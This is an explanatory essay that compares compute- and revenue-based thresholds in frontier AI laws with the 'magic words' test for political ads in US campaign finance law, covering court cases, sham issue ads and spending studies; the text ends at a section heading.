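# Bright-line triggers in AI law and the lessons of campaign finance

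## What is a bright-line trigger, and why do lawmakers use one?

A bright-line trigger is a condition that decides whether a law's duties apply and that anyone can check without exercising judgment. It is usually a number or a fixed form of words. For example, a television ad broadcast a week before an American election might accuse a senator of betraying retired people and tell viewers to call her office and complain, without using the word "vote". For about a quarter of a century, American law mostly treated such an ad as discussion of an issue, outside the rules on election advertising. Similarly, California's law on the most powerful AI models starts above 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, so a company that trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25, one percent less, has no duties under that law. Neither result depends on how the ad affects the election or what the model can do.

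Campaign finance law regulates contributions (money or services given to candidates, parties and political committees), spending on messages meant to influence elections, and disclosure of who paid. Federal law caps what one person may give a candidate, and until 2010 it barred corporations and unions from paying for election ads out of their general funds. A sponsor had to use money from permitted sources and report it only if its ad met the legal definition of an election ad. Otherwise, a corporation or union could spend any amount, usually without naming anyone. The best-known test was whether the ad used one of a handful of phrases, such as "vote for" and "defeat", which lawyers nicknamed the magic words.

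Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have a similar structure. Most measure training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several also include a test of the developer's revenue.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a bright-line trigger a rule, as opposed to a standard, which is a general test such as "reasonable" or "excessive" that someone has to apply case by case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that the difference is timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or agency settles the content of a standard afterwards. For example, lawmakers can set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour in advance, but if they ban "excessive" speed instead, a judge has to decide after a crash how fast was too fast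 for the road and weather.

Timing also determines who has to work out what the law should be. To write a good speed limit, lawmakers have to study roads and accidents in advance. With a standard they can skip most of that work, but every driver who wants to know the law must predict what a judge would decide, and each judge has to think the question through. Lawmakers do most of the work for a rule at the start, while drivers and judges repeat the work for a standard each time they use it. Kaplow therefore argues that rules suit frequent conduct and standards suit rare conduct.

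Some invented numbers make the point. Say a rule costs $1 million to draft and $100 each time someone consults or applies it, and a standard costs $100,000 to draft and $1,000 each time. After *n* uses the rule has cost 1,000,000 + 100*n* and the standard 100,000 + 1,000*n*. The two are equal at 1,000 uses, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. If the question comes up only 30 times, the standard costs $130,000 and the rule just over $1 million. (The comparison shifts somewhat once courts have decided a few cases, because their precedents start to fill in the standard and later users can rely on them.)

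People also behave differently under a bright-line rule than under a vague standard. A speed limit is easy to learn, so most drivers learn it. When learning the law means paying for a legal opinion, some people will guess instead. Bold people guess in their own favor, while cautious people give up things the law would have allowed. Lawyers call this avoidance a chilling effect, and it matters a great deal when the activity is political speech.

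The case for a bright-line rule is stronger when many people have to apply it. Few companies can afford to train the largest AI models, and the technology moves fast enough to make a numerical threshold outdated within a couple of years. But I think the relevant count is everyone who has to ask whether the law covers them, including thousands of smaller developers for whom a quick and certain "no" is valuable.

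Lawmakers also use a bright line because developers can tell before training whether a law will cover them, and outsiders can check afterward. A developer can, for example, estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts. California's law reflects these aims, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

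Once a developer is covered, the same law relies heavily on standards. The developer must deal with "catastrophic risk", which the legislature defined as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Deciding what is foreseeable and material takes judgment, and the bright line determines only which developers must make those judgments and publish them.

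### What a line catches and what it misses

Training compute is an imperfect stand-in for danger. Suppose developers release 100 general-purpose models in a year, and 20 of them could help cause a catastrophe. Larger models are more likely to be among the 20, so lawmakers set a threshold at some amount of compute. Thirty models exceed it, and 15 of those are dangerous. The threshold therefore covers 15 harmless models, which is over-inclusion, and leaves out five dangerous ones, which is under-inclusion.

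Lawmakers could lower the line until 60 models exceed it, which might catch 19 of the dangerous models along with 41 harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing a dangerous model is five times as bad as burdening a harmless one, the original line is better, because its weighted errors total 15 + (5 × 5) = 40 and the lower line's total 41 + (5 × 1) = 46. If a miss is ten times as bad, the totals are 65 and 51, and the lower line is better.

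California's legislators openly accepted both kinds of error. In the findings of SB 53, they said they did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation.

Kaplow pointed out that these errors come from a rule being simple, and that a rule need not be simple. A speed limit, for example, can vary with the weather, the hour and the weight of the vehicle. His later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), treats the precision of a law and the choice between rules and standards as separate topics. An AI law can likewise combine compute with revenue to spare small firms. But when a duty applies only to developers that exceed both thresholds, a developer can avoid it by staying under either one.

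### Avoidance and violation

The arithmetic above is based on a fixed set of 100 models, but developers can see the line and plan around it. If the developers of four dangerous models just above the line cut their counted compute to just below it, without breaking the law or making the models safer, the number of misses rises from five to nine.

Avoidance means arranging one's affairs to stay lawfully outside a rule while defeating its purpose. "Gaming" is a looser word for the same thing. Violation means breaking a rule that does apply. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations and conceals a quarter of them to escape its duties has committed a violation, and inspectors or whistleblowers may expose it. A company that redesigns its training to use 9.9 × 10^25 operations has nothing to conceal. Not every model below the line is a case of avoidance. A developer may have run out of money, or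 may have chosen to build a weaker and safer model, which does not defeat the law's purpose.

Even in tax law, lawyers have argued over this boundary for generations. Cornut St-Pierre's *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* describes a debate in which some writers equate tax avoidance with ordinary planning, while others group it with fraudulent evasion because the two have the same goal and effect and are so hard to tell apart.

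*The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, a 1991 article by the socio-legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, is among the works cited there for the second view. It discusses "creative compliance", the use of a law's own wording to escape its control without breaking it. British companies did this in their accounts in the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in the group's accounts, and the definition of a subsidiary depended largely on whether the parent held more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. Because the definition was precise, a company's advisers knew exactly which features to avoid. The company could take exactly half the equity in a business, appoint half the directors, and give its own directors extra votes, so that it ran the business but kept the debts off its books.

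McBarnet and Whelan also doubted that rules are as predictable as they look, and their doubt applies to AI law. The figure 10^26 is exact, but California's definition counts compute used for later "material modifications" as well as for the original training run, and people can disagree about which modifications are material. The revenue test adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controller with it, and people can also disagree about what counts as control. The rule is predictable for a developer far from the line, but one that has designed its business to sit just outside the line risks a court reading these terms differently.

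### The AI triggers now on the books

Four major frontier AI laws use bright-line triggers. The European Union's (European Commission, *Article 51*) and California's already apply. New York's (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) and Illinois's (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Dates | Main duties | Text |
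| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute: presumption of "high impact capabilities" | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer: more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developer: also more than $500 million in annual revenue, with affiliates | January 1, 2026 | All: transparency report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days. Large: also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | AGORA |
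| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same two tests as California | January 1, 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two tests as California | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | Illinois General Assembly |

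The European threshold is less conclusive than the American ones. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a model crossing 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold is therefore a proxy for a standard, and staying under it guarantees less than it would in California.

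The EU threshold is also old. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. The Commission can amend the threshold itself, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make a change.

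Published summaries of New York's RAISE Act conflict over whether a developer must also have spent $100 million on compute to be covered. The original act had a compute-cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. Some summaries, such as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety* (2025), describe the text she signed, while the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the planned amended version. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

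New York law has no $100 million compute-cost test. Senate Bill 8828 repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one. The new article uses the 10^26 figure to define a frontier model and adds only the $500 million revenue test to define a large frontier developer.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the state is the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard. The laws' shared definitions help a developer that wants to stay outside them, because a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold in all three states, although that is almost ten times the European threshold.

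The revenue line matters because, in each of the three states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to publish a required document or report an incident. A company with a model above 10^26 operations and $400 million in revenue, counting its affiliates, must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the attorney general cannot seek those penalties if it fails to.

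## Why did the Supreme Court draw a bright line for political ads?

The Supreme Court, not Congress, created the magic words test. Congress had used a standard in the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, which counted money as campaign money if someone gave or spent it "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election. Any group that raised or spent more than $1,000 a year for that purpose was a "political committee" and had to register with the government and disclose the name, address and occupation of everyone who gave it more than $100. Congress never explained what "for the purpose of influencing" meant.

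Another part of the Act capped what candidates could spend on advertising. To stop candidates from evading the cap through friends, Congress barred newspapers from charging for an ad "on behalf of" a candidate unless the candidate certified in writing that the cost was within the cap. Officials then issued regulations requiring sponsors of ads "derogating" a candidate's stand on campaign issues to state whether a rival candidate had authorized the ad. A publisher who willfully broke these rules risked a $5,000 fine and five years in prison.

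In 1974, after the fundraising scandals of President Nixon's re-election campaign, Congress made it a crime for people and groups acting on their own to spend more than $1,000 a year "relative to a clearly identified candidate". A full-page ad in one big-city newspaper cost $6,971.04 at the time, so even a quarter-page ad could exceed the limit.

### Two newspaper ads

By then, the 1971 wording had already led to two court cases. On May 31, 1972, the National Committee for Impeachment paid $17,850 for a two-page ad in the New York Times that called on Congress to impeach Nixon over the Vietnam War. About half of the ad reprinted an impeachment resolution from the House of Representatives. The rest included an "honor roll" of members of Congress who backed the resolution, a promise of money and publicity for House candidates, and a donation coupon.

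Three organizations complained to the General Accounting Office, which then helped to enforce the Act. One was Nixon's own campaign, the Committee for the Re-election of the President. Another was the reform group Common Cause, which had apparently filed 284 complaints about various campaigns. According to an affidavit from its research director, this was the only one that the government was prosecuting by August. The government argued that the sponsors were an unregistered political committee, and a trial judge ordered them to stop raising and spending money until they registered. (The order never took full effect, because appeals judges suspended it while they considered the case.)

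The government argued in part that the ad's sponsors must have been trying to influence the election, because Nixon was a candidate, the war was a campaign issue, and the ad attacked his stand on it. Judge Oakes (1972), in *United States of America v. the National Committee for Impeachment*, replied that this reasoning would make every little Audubon Society chapter a political committee, because the environment is an issue in one campaign after another. He said the same of a Boy Scout troop that advertised for members to combat juvenile delinquency.

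The appeals court reversed the order. It avoided the constitutional question by reading the Act narrowly. Under this reading, spending was "for the purpose of influencing" an election only if a candidate had authorized or controlled it, and the Act applied only to groups whose major purpose was to elect candidates. Oakes admitted that this would make enforcement harder, because officials would have to work out each group's major purpose.

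The impeachment group had got its ad into print, but the Times refused one that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its New York branch offered in September 1972. The ad opposed a Nixon-backed bill to limit the busing of pupils under court desegregation orders, and it named 102 House members who had opposed such limits. The ACLU's own rules forbid it to support or oppose candidates, but every House seat was up for election that November. The newspaper's lawyers concluded that it needed certificates from the candidates to run the ad.

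The ACLU sued, and the officials in charge of the Act then swore that the ad was not "on behalf of" anyone and did not make the ACLU a political committee. They thought it disparaged Nixon's stand on busing, which would have required a statement that no candidate had authorized it. But the Times had rejected the ad, in the weeks before an election, because it lacked certificates that the officials considered unnecessary. The Times printed the ad on October 27, the day after a court barred the government from prosecuting.

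In *Am. Civil Liberties Union, Inc. v. Jennings*, Judge Parker (1973) explained why a newspaper would behave this way. The newspaper had to decide whether an ad was on behalf of a candidate, the Act gave it almost no guidance, and its staff faced prison if they guessed wrong. Under the regulations on derogatory ads, publishers were to resolve any reasonable doubt by demanding a certificate. A candidate who disliked an ad's sponsor could block the ad by refusing to sign.

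Sponsors also could not rely on officials to be consistent. Parker noted that the General Accounting Office had taken the opposite position on the strikingly similar impeachment ad. The court struck down the certification rule as a prior restraint, a barrier to speech before publication, and adopted the narrow reading of "political committee" from the impeachment case. The Supreme Court vacated the ruling as moot in 1975.

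These two cases show the Act's chilling effect, but not how much speech it suppressed, since people who drop an ad rarely sue. In the ACLU's case, the most cautious party was the newspaper, which had no stake in the message.

### *Buckley v. Valeo*

The Supreme Court dealt with both vague phrases in *Buckley v. Valeo*. According to a summary by the Federal Election Commission, which enforces the Act, Senator James Buckley of New York, the former presidential candidate Eugene McCarthy and others sued in January 1975, and the Court ruled on January 30, 1976. The plaintiffs included the New York Civil Liberties Union, which had co-sponsored the busing ad.

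The Supreme Court first considered the $1,000 limit. Congress had defined "expenditure", "candidate" and "clearly identified", but not "relative to". This was a serious defect because the Court demands unusual precision in criminal laws about political speech. The justices interpreted "relative to" a candidate as "advocating the election or defeat" of that candidate, because the same provision later used those words to describe spending.

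The lower court had thought this reading cured the vagueness. The justices disagreed, because the distinction between discussing candidates and advocating their election "may often dissolve in practical application". For example, if a senator running for re-election wrote an unpopular farm bill, most arguments about the bill will mention the senator. Someone who attacks the bill a month before the election is discussing an issue and may also be costing the senator votes.

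The Court based the line on an ad's words so that sponsors could check their own scripts against it. A test based on the sponsor's intent or the audience's understanding would leave sponsors guessing what viewers or a judge would infer. Quoting *Thomas v. Collins*, a 1945 case about labor organizers, the Court explained that speakers under such a test cannot be sure of staying within the law and have to "hedge and trim".

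The justices therefore read the limit as covering only messages that "in express terms advocate the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate". Footnote 52 of the opinion gives eight examples of such terms. Three oppose a candidate ("defeat", "reject" and "vote against"), and five favor one ("elect", "support", "vote for", "Smith for Congress" and "cast your ballot for"). The Court presented no evidence that ads containing these words sway more voters than other ads do.

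The Brennan Center's *Campaign Advertising and Issue Advocacy* (2008), a guide for people drafting state laws, explains that this reading addressed overbreadth as well as vagueness. A clear law can still be overbroad if it covers too much protected speech, as a ban on all ads that name a politician would.

The Court struck down the $1,000 limit even after narrowing it, partly because the narrowed version would be so easy to avoid. A sponsor who stayed away from express advocacy could spend any amount promoting a candidate. The justices wrote that expecting people who wanted to buy influence to have trouble with this would "naively underestimate" their "ingenuity and resourcefulness". They also thought independent spending was less corrupting than a contribution, because the candidate has not arranged it and it may even backfire. The law treats spending that the candidate has arranged as a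 contribution, so the cap on contributions still applies to it.

The Act also required individuals and groups other than political committees to report spending of more than $100 a year "for the purpose of influencing" an election. The Court upheld this disclosure rule after narrowing it to express advocacy as well.

The same gap could justify striking down the spending limit but not the disclosure rule because the rules had different purposes. Suppose a sponsor has $500,000 to spend and wants a favor from a future senator. A $1,000 limit on ads that say "vote for" won't stop this sponsor, who will spend the money on ads without those words. But if 40 out of 100 sponsors use express words and file reports, voters still learn who those 40 are. The Court conceded that the gap "might have been fatal" to the disclosure rule if its only purpose had been to prevent corruption.

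Bradley Smith, a law professor who later became an FEC commissioner, argues in *"Sham" Issue Ads and Sham Campaign Reform* (2000) that the justices knowingly accepted that sponsors would avoid the line, in order to protect free speech. This fits the disclosure rule, which the Court upheld knowing that it was incomplete. It fits the spending limit less well, because the Court treated easy avoidance as a reason to strike down the limit.

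The table shows what became of the vague wording.

| Provision | Wording | Result in *Buckley* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 yearly limit on independent spending | "relative to a clearly identified candidate" | Narrowed to express advocacy, then struck down |
| Reports by other individuals and groups spending over $100 a year | "for the purpose of influencing" | Narrowed to express advocacy and upheld |
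| Registration and reports by political committees | Same phrase | Limited to groups that a candidate controls or whose major purpose is electing candidates; upheld |
| $1,000 limit on a person's contributions to a candidate, per election | Same phrase | Upheld; covers gifts to campaigns, money earmarked for them and spending arranged with a candidate |

The Court also struck down limits on candidates' total spending and on their use of their own money, though for reasons unrelated to vague wording.

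The magic words test applied to everyone except groups that exist to elect candidates (third row of the table). Those groups must report their spending however their ads are worded, because the Court assumed that all of it relates to campaigns. In 1976 Congress adopted the Court's reading by writing "expressly advocating" into the statute.

### Eight examples or a closed list?

The footnote introduces its eight phrases with "such as", which suggests they are examples. But the phrases were meant to let speakers know whether the law applied to them, and an open-ended list does this less well than a closed one. Lower courts spent the next two decades disagreeing about how far beyond the list they could go.

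An early strict ruling was the Second Circuit's *Fed. Election Comm'n v. Cent. Long Island Tax Reform Immediately Comm* (1980). A tax reform group had put out a leaflet that showed a local congressman's picture and criticized his voting record. It did not mention his party, an opponent or any election. The FEC argued that implied encouragement to vote against him was enough for the law to cover the leaflet. The judges called this position "totally meritless".

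The Supreme Court returned to the question once in this period, in *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986). Pepper (1997), in *Recasting the Issue Ad*, a law review article critical of the test, describes the newsletter at issue. An anti-abortion group told readers before a primary that "no pro-life candidate can win in November without your vote in September", listed the candidates and printed "Vote Pro-Life" on the back page. The group never wrote "vote for Smith", but it identified the pro-life candidates, so readers could tell which candidates it meant. The Court held that this was express advocacy.

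The ruling loosened the express advocacy test slightly but gave it a much larger role by applying it to the ban on election spending by corporations and unions, which had far more money than most individual sponsors. As the First Circuit later said in *Clifton v. Federal Election*, the ban did not stop corporations and unions from engaging in issue advocacy, including publishing candidates' records and positions.

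### One ad under both tests

The clearest disagreement was over a full-page ad that Harvey Furgatch bought in the New York Times on October 28, 1980, a week before the presidential election. Under the headline "Don't let him do it", Furgatch accused President Jimmy Carter of degrading the electoral process, of calling Ronald Reagan unpatriotic, and of trying to buy whole cities and industries with public money. He warned that if Carter succeeded, the country would have "four more years of incoherencies, ineptness and illusion", and he ended by repeating the headline. He ran the ad again in the Boston Globe three days before the election, spending about $25,000 in all. He did not report the spending, and the FEC sued him.

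The trial judge applied the strict test. According to the FEC's summary of the case, he set aside the ad's purpose and likely effect and asked whether "Don't let him do it" was equivalent to "vote against Carter". He decided it was not, because "it" could refer to Carter's campaign tactics and conduct in office, in which case Furgatch was urging readers to stop those things. Since nothing in the ad told readers to vote, Furgatch had no duty to report the ad.

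The Ninth Circuit reversed. Judge Farris (1987), in *Federal Election Commission v. Harvey Furgatch*, wrote that a test confined to the magic words or near-perfect synonyms would protect speech "only at the expense of eviscerating" the Act. He proposed reading the ad as a whole, with limited reference to outside events, and asking three questions:

1. Does the message have only one plausible meaning?
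2. Does it contain a clear plea for action, as opposed to information?
3. Is it clear that the action is a vote for or against a particular candidate?

If reasonable people could answer the third question differently, the ad is not express advocacy.

Farris then applied the test to Furgatch's ad. "Don't let him" is a command, so the ad calls for some kind of action. Readers could not sue the president for his remarks or arrest him. They could stop him only by voting for someone else, and the publication date, less than a week before the election in the Globe's case, left no doubt that this was what Furgatch wanted. The ad was therefore express advocacy, and Furgatch should have reported it.

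Furgatch had argued that if an ad's meaning were express, nobody would be in court debating it. The Ninth Circuit didn't fully answer this argument. Judge Farris agreed with the trial judge that the case was "a very close call", yet concluded that reasonable minds could not dispute what the ad meant, even though the trial judge had disputed it. A sponsor planning an ad for the next election would have had trouble predicting how a court would rule.

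The two tests would probably have agreed on slightly different versions of the ad. If Furgatch had added "Vote against Carter", he would have had to report the ad under either test. If he had instead added "Call the White House and tell him to stop", the strict test would still not have covered the ad, and the Ninth Circuit's looser test probably wouldn't have either, because readers would have had something to do other than vote. The looser test covered the actual ad, which didn't say what readers should do, but Furgatch could probably have avoided that test by adding one sentence.

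### The strict reading prevails

Most other courts refused to follow the Ninth Circuit. MTSU's encyclopedia article *Express Advocacy* reports that almost all the federal appeals courts that considered the question required express words. The FEC wrote a version of the Ninth Circuit's test into a regulation in 1995, but a federal judge in Maine struck it down the following year in *Maine Right to Life Committee v. FEC*, and the First Circuit affirmed. In *FEC v. Christian Action Network* (1997), which concerned a television commercial attacking Bill Clinton, Judge Luttig of the Fourth Circuit wrote that corporate spending on a message broke the law only if the message used "explicit words" of advocacy.

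Even a strict test took some judgment to apply. In *Federal Election Com'n v. Christian Coalition* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered whether express advocacy was limited to specified phrases or allowed an inquiry into a message's "clearly intended effect". According to the Federalist Society's *Free Speech and the Christian Coalition Case* (1999), an account by the Coalition's own lawyers, Judge Joyce Hens Green rejected the FEC's broad inquiry but did not limit the test to a list of phrases. She looked mainly at whether a message's verbs told the audience to take electoral action.

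In one speech, the Coalition's director predicted that a Montana congressman would be "sent bags packing" in November. Green called this "prophecy rather than advocacy" and ruled that it was not covered, even though "the implicit message is unmistakable". But she found express advocacy in a mailing that offered to help readers prepare for their "trip to the voting booth" and praised Newt Gingrich, the only incumbent congressman with a primary, as a "Christian Coalition 100 percenter". The mailing did not use any of the eight phrases to tell readers to vote for him.

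The two sides of the debate therefore describe the same cases differently. The Brennan Center says that most courts required magic words or their synonyms. Smith replies that no court ever insisted on particular words, and he cites the Massachusetts newsletter and the Gingrich mailing case as proof. He is right that the list was never completely closed, but this made little difference to a sponsor who wanted to stay outside the law's reach. Such a sponsor could easily write an ad with no instruction to vote, and so didn't have to work out which synonyms a judge might accept. Smith concedes that without such words a prosecution was "extremely difficult".

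## How did sham issue ads escape the law?

The Supreme Court had predicted the gap in 1976, but groups did not use it heavily to influence elections until 1996. That year the AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of labor unions, tried to win the House back for the Democrats. Starting in the spring, it ran television ads in up to 44 districts criticizing the voting records of Republicans in their first or second term. The ads avoided express advocacy, so the ban on union money did not apply.

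Krasno and Seltz (2000) recount in *Buying Time* that Republican estimates of the AFL-CIO's spending on issue ads ranged from less than $20 million to well over $100 million. Nobody outside the AFL-CIO's leadership knew the real figure, because the unions did not have to report it. Most observers later accepted the AFL-CIO's own figure of $35 million, though they could not verify it.

Any outside group that left the magic words out of an ad avoided the limits on who could pay for it and how much they could give, and did not have to report it. Campaign lawyers called money raised outside the federal limits "soft money". According to Franz (2006), lawyers for parties and interest groups relied on the magic words test from 1996 to 2002 to decide how their clients could pay for a television ad. Parties gained less than outside groups because they still had to disclose their spending and cover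 part of the cost with money raised within the federal limits.

Candidates could not escape the law this way, because it treated every ad they paid for as an election ad, whatever its wording. A candidate could take at most $1,000 from a person and $5,000 from a political action committee (PAC), and had to name everyone who gave more than $200.

### The Yellowtail ad

In 1996 Bill Yellowtail, a Democrat, ran for Montana's only House seat. Time magazine reported that the race was nearly tied two weeks before the vote, when a television ad appeared that opened with "Who is Bill Yellowtail?" The narrator said that Yellowtail preached family values but had hit his wife, was a convicted criminal, and had failed to pay child support. The ad ended with "Call Bill Yellowtail. Tell him to support family values." Yellowtail lost, though nobody knows whether the ad was the reason.

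The sponsor was Citizens for Reform, a nonprofit corporation. A year later, according to Time, Yellowtail was still trying to find out who was behind it. Democrats on a Senate committee concluded that a consulting firm, Triad Management Services, had created the group and a sister organization with money from a few wealthy interests, and that the two had spent $3 million to $4 million in 29 House and Senate races. Citizens for Reform denied that Triad had created it.

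Suppose the group had changed only the ad's last line.

| | As broadcast | With a new last line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last line | "Call Bill Yellowtail. Tell him to support family values." | "Vote against Bill Yellowtail." |
| Legal category | Issue advocacy | Express advocacy |
| Who could pay | Anyone, including a corporation or union using its general funds | Individuals, or a political committee using limited donations from individuals |
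| Reports to the FEC | None | Spending above $250; a political committee also names its larger donors |

Citizens for Reform was a corporation, so it could not have paid for the second version from its general funds unless it qualified for a narrow exception for some nonprofits. But Montana viewers would have heard the same accusations at the same point in the campaign in either version. The broadcast version named no pending bill that a phone call might have affected. In *McConnell v. Federal Election Comm'n*, Justices Stevens and O'Connor (2003) wrote that the idea that this ad was purely a discussion of family values "strains credulity". Even the Ninth Circuit's looser test would probably not have covered the broadcast version, because its last line asked for a phone call.

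The wording protected the sponsor only if it had acted independently. That October, the manager of the campaign committee for Rick Hill, Yellowtail's opponent, complained to the FEC about the ad. In the complaint, Murphy (1996) said that Hill's committee had not authorized the ad and had demanded that Citizens for Reform stop running it. But according to the FEC's *General Counsel's Brief*, the chairman of the Montana Democratic Party alleged in 1998 that Hill's committee had coordinated the advertising with Triad and Citizens for Reform. The dispute was about who had planned the ad, because spending that a candidate has arranged can count as a contribution.

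### How much money was involved

Outside groups did not have to report issue ads, so researchers had to estimate the spending. The best-known totals come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Its *Issue Advertising in the 1999-2000 Election Cycle*, by Jamieson, Slass and Falk, compared three two-year election cycles.

| Election cycle | Estimated spending on issue ads | Different ads found | Sponsors found |
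| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995–96 | $135–150 million | About 100 | Relatively few |
| 1997–98 | $250–341 million | 423 | 77 |
| 1999–2000 | More than $509 million | 1,139 | 130 |

The Republican and Democratic parties together accounted for almost $162 million of the 2000 total. The largest outside spender was Citizens for Better Medicare, a group funded mostly by the pharmaceutical industry, at $65 million. Next were the Coalition to Protect America's Health Care ($30 million), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce ($25.5 million), the AFL-CIO ($21.1 million), and the National Rifle Association and U.S. Term Limits ($20 million each). Viewers could learn little from some of the groups' names. Republicans for Clean Air, for example, was two businesspeople who supported George W. Bush.

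These totals are rough because the researchers built them from press reports, sponsors' statements and, for 2000, a tracking firm's estimates of airtime prices. The Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance in the 2000 Federal Elections* gives a much lower estimate of $208–309 million for issue advocacy by parties and groups in that cycle.

The Annenberg totals also include ads that had little to do with elections, so spending on sham issue ads was lower than the totals. In 1998 the tobacco industry spent $40 million on a campaign against a tobacco bill, and in the 2000 cycle the Business Roundtable spent $10 million on a campaign about trade with China.

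The timing of the ads is better evidence that many of them were about elections. Jamieson and colleagues sorted the ads of the 2000 cycle by whether they made a case for or against a candidate, dealt with legislation, or promoted the sponsor's general image. The share of different ads that made a case for or against a candidate was 43 percent before September 2000 and 89 percent from September to Election Day. The latter figure rises to 94 percent if each television broadcast is counted separately.

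### The *Buying Time* studies

Krasno and Seltz worked at the Brennan Center, which favored tighter campaign finance laws. Their book on the 1998 congressional elections used data from the Campaign Media Analysis Group, a commercial firm whose equipment detected political commercials as they aired in the 75 largest television markets, home to more than 80 percent of Americans. For each commercial, the firm recorded when and where it ran and produced a storyboard with the full script and a still picture every few seconds. The 1998 data covered more than 2,100 commercials and 300,000 broadcasts.

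A team at Arizona State University then answered a fixed list of questions about each storyboard. Salon (2000) describes the team as five undergraduates, a graduate student and a professor, working with the study's authors. Most of the questions were factual, such as whether the ad named a candidate. One required the team to judge whether the ad's purpose was to inform people or urge action on a bill or issue, or to "generate support or opposition for a particular candidate". An ad without magic words counted as a sham if the team chose the second answer.

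In 1998 the coders judged every issue ad by a party to be a sham, along with 30 percent of those by interest groups. Students at the University of Wisconsin did the coding for the 2000 election. Holman and McLoughlin (2002) reported in *Buying Time*, the sequel about that election, that 86 percent of groups' issue ads in the last 60 days before the vote were shams. They estimated that parties and groups had spent $30 million on such ads in 1998 and more than $200 million in 2000. Part of the increase came from the presidential race, since there was none in 1998. In congressional races alone, the parties' spending on sham ads rose from $20.5 million to $79 million.

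Krasno and Seltz used three ads from 1998 to show what was wrong with the magic words test. Late in Kentucky's Senate race, the Democrat, Scotty Baesler, ran an ad 454 times accusing his opponent, Jim Bunning, of voting for a tax loophole for billionaires. The state Democratic Party ran an ad 663 times that made the same accusation and ended by urging viewers to "tell Bunning" to drop the loophole. The third ad, from the Business Roundtable, ran 18 times in Washington that September. In it, a talking goat urged viewers to call Congress about opening foreign markets to American farmers.

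None of the three ads used magic words. Baesler's ad legally counted as an election ad because a candidate had paid for it. The magic words test put the party's ad in the same category as the goat ad.

### Why the 9 percent figure mattered

The coders also counted how often candidates used the magic words in their own ads. The share was 4 percent in 1998 and 9 percent in 2000, according to the Brennan Center's *Magic Words* (2000). (Holman and McLoughlin give the second figure as 10 percent.)

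Candidates had no legal reason to avoid the magic words, but 91% of their ads in 2000 didn't use them. A judge who applied the magic words test to the scripts of those ads, without knowing the sponsors, would have classified them as discussion of issues, even though they were all election ads. An outside group's ad could therefore also avoid the words and still be about the election.

The figure also showed that sponsors lost little by dropping the magic words, since most professional campaigners left them out anyway. As the Brennan Center noted, commercial advertisers also avoid direct instructions. Nike's slogan, "Just Do It", didn't tell people to buy shoes.

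Judge Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court in Washington wrote that since 1996 the ban on corporate and union money in elections had "become a fiction", and that sponsors could get around it "with minimal effort". When the case reached the Supreme Court, the majority called the magic words test "functionally meaningless" and upheld the 2002 law Congress had passed to replace it.

Smith denied that courts used a fixed list of words and dismissed the 4 percent figure as irrelevant. He has a point about the number, since a judge might have found express advocacy in somewhat more than 4 percent of the candidates' ads. But Holman and McLoughlin wrote that candidates, parties and groups seldom used the listed words "or anything comparable". Even a more flexible test would have missed the Yellowtail ad.

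Apollonio and Carne (2005), in *Interest Group Advocacy and the Power of "Magic Words"*, object that candidates are the wrong comparison because they spend much of a campaign introducing themselves and ask for votes only near the end, and because many incumbents face no serious opponent. The 1998 data partly support them. Use of the magic words rose in the final week before the vote, but only to 9 percent of the ads that the law treated as electioneering.

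### The dispute over the coders

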